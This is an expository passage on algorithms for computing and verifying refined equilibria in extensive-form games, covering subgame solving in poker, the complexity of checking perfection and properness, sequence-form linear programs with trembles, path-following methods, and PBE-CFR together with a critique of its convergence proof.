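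Denti's costly observation also selects the beer equilibrium, but it doesn't necessarily remove the threat in the entry game. If the incumbent can order its managers to fight any entrant without checking whether one has arrived, the order costs nothing while everyone stays out, and the incumbent saves the cost of looking.

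## Computing and checking refined equilibria

A poker program needs a plan for unexpected moves. Such programs usually compute a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same expected payoff, called the value, against any opponent, but it may fail to punish a mistake. Suppose the opponent can settle by paying the program 1, or play on, after which the program chooses between winning 2 and winning 10. The opponent settles in every equilibrium, so judged from the start of the game, planning to take the 2 is as good as planning to take the 10. But if the opponent plays on by mistake, a program that planned to take the 2 wins 8 less than it could.

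*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that an unrefined equilibrium can also do badly against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Strong poker programs first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, the blueprint, and then recompute parts of it during play. Since they don't know how the opponent has played so far, they solve a modified game, the gadget game. In one version, the opponent can continue or stop and take the payoff it could have got against the blueprint.

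In Kubíček and colleagues' example, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 either guesses, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads, which gives player 1 an average of 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails. In the gadget game, player 2 has no reason to continue if player 1's new strategy does at least as well as the blueprint against each choice, so any such strategy belongs to an equilibrium. Both the blueprint and guessing heads and tails equally often meet this condition. In the full game, however, the blueprint guarantees player 1 an average of only −1/2, while guessing equally often guarantees 1/2.

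Kubíček and colleagues make player 2 continue with a small probability, so that forfeiting lowers player 1's payoff in the gadget game too. In standard benchmark games, this can more than halve the program's exploitability, which is the amount above the game's value that a perfect opponent could win from it.

### Checking, finding one and finding all

To check a weak PBE, a computer finds the best plan at each information set under the given beliefs and checks that the on-path beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, add a test for Bonanno's version of PBE, in which the computer tries to build a plausibility ranking of the nodes that fits the assessment. Sequential equilibrium is harder to check because the beliefs must come from some sequence of trembles. Cao and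 Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, point out that Kreps and Wilson's definition gives no method for constructing such a sequence.

*Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) proves that checking whether a given equilibrium of a three-player game is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the size of the game. The proof starts with any three-player game and a number r. It adds an action, Stop, for each player and gives player 1 a payoff of r if anybody stops. Players 2 and 3 always get 0, so all their actions are best responses, whatever the trembles. "Everybody stops" is perfect if players 2 and 3 can tremble in a way that keeps player 1's payoff below r in the original game, and it isn't perfect if player 1 can always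 get more than r. Deciding between these two cases was already known to be NP-hard.

In a two-player game with simultaneous moves, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, and a computer can check this quickly. Checking whether an equilibrium is proper is NP-hard even with two players, according to *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

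Finding an equilibrium can be easier than checking one, because the solver can choose the trembles. In two-player zero-sum games, polynomial-time algorithms can find sequential, perfect, quasi-perfect and proper equilibria. With two players and arbitrary payoffs, finding a perfect, quasi-perfect or proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can solve a PPAD problem by following a path of easy steps, but the path may be extremely long, and nobody knows a fast general method. The strategies in a perfect equilibrium, combined with suitable beliefs, form a sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibria satisfy the usual definitions of PBE, so methods for finding perfect equilibria also find PBE.

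Zhang and colleagues settled the problem of computing proper equilibria in game trees, which had been open for about two decades. Properness depends on a ranking of a player's complete plans, and a player with 30 two-way decisions has over a billion of them. They show that a solver can rank the individual choices instead. In the simplest case, where the decisions don't affect one another, the solver assigns probability ε to the mistake that lowers the player's payoff least, ε² to the next, and so on. Some mixture of the complete plans always produces these probabilities and respects the full ranking.

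Finding all equilibria is the hardest task. In the second version of the entry game, the incumbent may fight with any probability from 1/2 to 1 in a sequential equilibrium, so a complete answer has to include ranges of probabilities. Konicki and colleagues review an algorithm that Azhar, McLennan and Reif published in 2005. For each set of endings that play might reach with positive probability, the algorithm generates polynomial equations and inequalities for the sequential equilibria that reach exactly those endings. A game with 40 endings has about a trillion such sets, so the algorithm works only for small games. The same is true of a more recent symbolic solver by Graf, Engesser and Nebel.

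### Linear programs with symbolic trembles

A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has over a million plans. The sequence form avoids listing them by giving a weight $r(q)$ to each sequence $q$ of the player's own actions, which in this example requires at most 41 weights. The weight is the player's contribution to the probability of reaching that point. If $qa$ is the sequence $q$ followed by action $a$, the weights must satisfy

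$$r(\varnothing)=1,\qquad \sum_a r(qa)=r(q),\qquad r\ge 0,$$

and the probability of taking $a$ after $q$ is $r(qa)/r(q)$. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's weights. In a zero-sum game, the player can therefore find an equilibrium strategy with a linear program that maximizes the guaranteed payoff. With other payoffs, the conditions form a linear complementarity problem, which requires each action either to be optimal or to have zero weight. Lemke's algorithm solves it by moving from one candidate solution to the next.

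Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, add trembles to this system. Their approach, with one more step to recover the off-path plans, works as follows:

1. Require $r(qa)\ge\varepsilon\,r(q)$, so that the player takes every action with probability at least ε.
2. Compute a value of ε small enough for the solution to keep the same form as ε goes to zero.
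3. Solve the problem at that value and note which constraints hold with equality.
4. Use those constraints to write each weight as a function of ε.
5. Divide the weights to get probabilities, and let ε go to zero.

The second step matters because an expression can have the wrong sign if ε is just an arbitrary small number. For example, 1 − 50ε is negative at ε = 0.1 but positive for all ε below 0.02. Farina and Gatti bound every coefficient that could appear and use the bounds to find a value of ε below which no relevant sign changes. This value can be tiny, but writing it down takes only a polynomial number of digits.

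Their own procedure sets ε to zero before dividing, which gives 0/0 off the equilibrium path. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses the earlier example to illustrate the problem, in which a player can take 1 now, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. With Ganzfried's trembles, waiting has weight ε/(1 + ε), and waiting and then choosing 1 has weight ε/(1 + ε)². Both weights go to zero with ε, but their ratio, 1/(1 + ε), goes to 1, so in the limit the player would choose 1 after waiting.

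The form of the minimum determines which refinement the method finds. Under Farina and Gatti's rule, the player must make more mistakes afterwards if she waits more often, so she takes the 1 now, as perfect equilibrium requires. Miltersen and Sørensen's 2010 method instead puts a fixed minimum on each sequence's weight, so waiting more often doesn't increase the required weight of the mistake. She is then willing to wait, which is consistent with quasi-perfect equilibrium. Ganzfried's constraints make worse actions much rarer than better ones at each information set, which gives a version of proper equilibrium.

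These exact methods handle very small numbers, which can make them numerically unstable. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm's general 2018 algorithm solves a series of ordinary linear programs with smaller and smaller trembles. According to *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022), this makes standard solvers practical.

### Following a path to a sequential equilibrium

Path-following methods start from a problem with an obvious solution, gradually change it into the game being solved, and track the solution along the way. Theodore Turocy's 2010 method tracks agent quantal response equilibria, starting with λ at 0, where players choose each action with equal probability, and raising λ to make mistakes rarer. The limit as λ grows is a sequential equilibrium.

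In the second version of the entry game, all probabilities start at 1/2. At λ = 2, strong firms enter about 75% of the time, weak firms enter 65% of the time, and the incumbent accommodates 77% of the time. At λ = 5, these figures are 99%, 98% and 93%, so the path is approaching the equilibrium in which both types enter.

Cao and Dang say that Turocy's method can have difficulty reaching the desired accuracy. They use an entropy term, which rewards randomizing, to keep every action's probability positive. Each player solves a separate, strictly convex optimization problem at each information set, so each problem has only one solution. Cao and Dang prove that sequential equilibria are limits of approximate equilibria that need to be optimal only one action at a time. Their method isn't restricted to two players or zero-sum payoffs, but it follows a path to one equilibrium rather than finding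 them all.

### Regret minimization with beliefs

Large poker programs often use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The computer plays both sides for many rounds, starting with equal probabilities. After each round, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions and adds this difference to the action's total regret. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, total regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In two-player zero-sum games, a suitably weighted average of the strategies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

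CFR weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that information set. If the opponent avoids it, the weight is zero and CFR doesn't improve the strategy there. PBE-CFR, Konicki and colleagues' version, removes this weight and uses the player's beliefs to calculate regret as if play had reached the information set. After each round it recalculates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies reach and dividing probability equally among the most plausible nodes elsewhere. At the end, it takes an unweighted average of the strategies and calculates beliefs from that average.

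Applying these rules to the second version of the entry game gives the following results.

| Round | Strong firm enters | Weak firm enters | Incumbent accommodates | Belief that an entrant is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 4 onwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first round, the weak firm regrets entering and the incumbent regrets fighting. The incumbent then accommodates, which makes entry profitable for both types, and the average approaches the equilibrium with entry.

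Dividing probability equally is convenient but can be wrong. Suppose chance determines the entrant's strength only after an unexpected entry, and the entrant is weak 99% of the time. The incumbent should then believe that the entrant is weak with probability 0.99, but equal division gives 1/2. The final beliefs avoid this problem if the average includes the first round, because every action then has positive probability and Bayes' rule applies everywhere.

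### The convergence proof

For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues state that PBE-CFR converges to a PBE. After T rounds, the most a player could gain by changing one action at an information set is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt T},$$

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs and |A| is the number of actions at that set. With Δ = 2 and three actions, 360,000 rounds would guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The one-deviation principle then extends the result from single actions to whole plans.

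One step of the proof needs more support. The theorem requires a bound on the regret of the average strategy, with beliefs calculated from that average. The standard theory of regret matching instead bounds the average regret over the rounds, with each round's regret calculated from that round's beliefs. In ordinary CFR, the weights connect these two regrets. PBE-CFR drops the weights, and Konicki and colleagues assert that the bound carries over "by definition".

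We can see why it might not by using the incumbent's payoffs from the second version of the entry game. Suppose that in half the rounds weak firms enter with probability 0.9 and strong ones with probability 0.1, so the incumbent's belief that an entrant is weak is 0.9. In the other half, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.09, so the belief is 0.1. The average belief is 1/2, and an incumbent that always accommodated would have no regret on average. But under the average strategies, weak firms enter with probability 0.455 and strong ones with probability 0.095, so the belief is 0.83 and the incumbent would gain about 0.48 by fighting. This doesn't prove that PBE-CFR fails in zero-sum games, but a complete proof that it works would have to rule out such cases.

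### Accuracy and speed

Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on games that aren't zero-sum, so even a complete proof would not cover them. In each round of their main test game, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees, player 1 acts, and player 2 sees that action before responding. Each combination of outcome and actions gives the players random rewards. They used about 1,200 smaller trees built from a version with four actions per player and about 800 from a version with five. For each tree, they recorded the largest gain available from changing one action at any information set. The table shows the averages, for games with payoffs on the order of 10.

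| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Four-action version | Five-action version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These errors are small, but they fall slowly after 1,000 rounds. Running ten times as many rounds reduces them by 30% and 15%, whereas the bound for zero-sum games would fall by 68%. PBE-CFR gives good approximations here, but the results don't show that the error goes to zero.

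PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, though the times were of the same order of magnitude. Most of the extra work comes from ranking the nodes. In the worst case, the time for each round grows with the size of the tree multiplied by the square of the largest number of actions at an information set.

### Building a model from simulations

Some games are too large to write out as a tree, but a computer can simulate them. Konicki and colleagues build a smaller tree in stages. At each stage, they solve the current tree, use deep reinforcement learning to train each player's good reply to that solution, and add these replies to the tree. They then run more simulations to estimate the new payoffs. The solution they choose at each stage affects which strategies they explore next.

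The experiments compared PBE from PBE-CFR with unrefined Nash equilibrium from CFR, running each algorithm for 500 rounds. In both cases, the model was judged by computing one of its Nash equilibria and measuring how much players could gain by deviating from it in the full game. Any advantage of PBE therefore came from exploring more useful strategies.

In a card-game variant where player 2 couldn't see player 1's latest action, PBE mostly led to better models, but the averages came from only five trials. In a bargaining game with private valuations and outside offers, neither solution was clearly better over 25 trials. Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs mattered less in the bargaining game because most of its information sets contained a single node, particularly after players had revealed information about their outside offers.

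### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Low regret doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium when payoffs aren't zero-sum. In Hillas and Kohlberg's coordination game, each player gets 10 if both choose the better action, 1 if both choose the other, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose they alternate between the two actions together. Each gets 5.5 on average, and would have got only 5 by always choosing the better action while the other player alternated, so neither has any regret. But their average strategies choose each action half the time, and these aren't an equilibrium because the best response to such a strategy is always to choose the better action.

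A mediator could sustain the alternating pattern by telling each player which action to take. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, add trembles to this concept, so that following the mediator's recommendations is a perfect equilibrium. They prove that a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players and any payoffs. But the players need a mediator they trust, and two firms deciding whether to enter and whether to fight may not have one.
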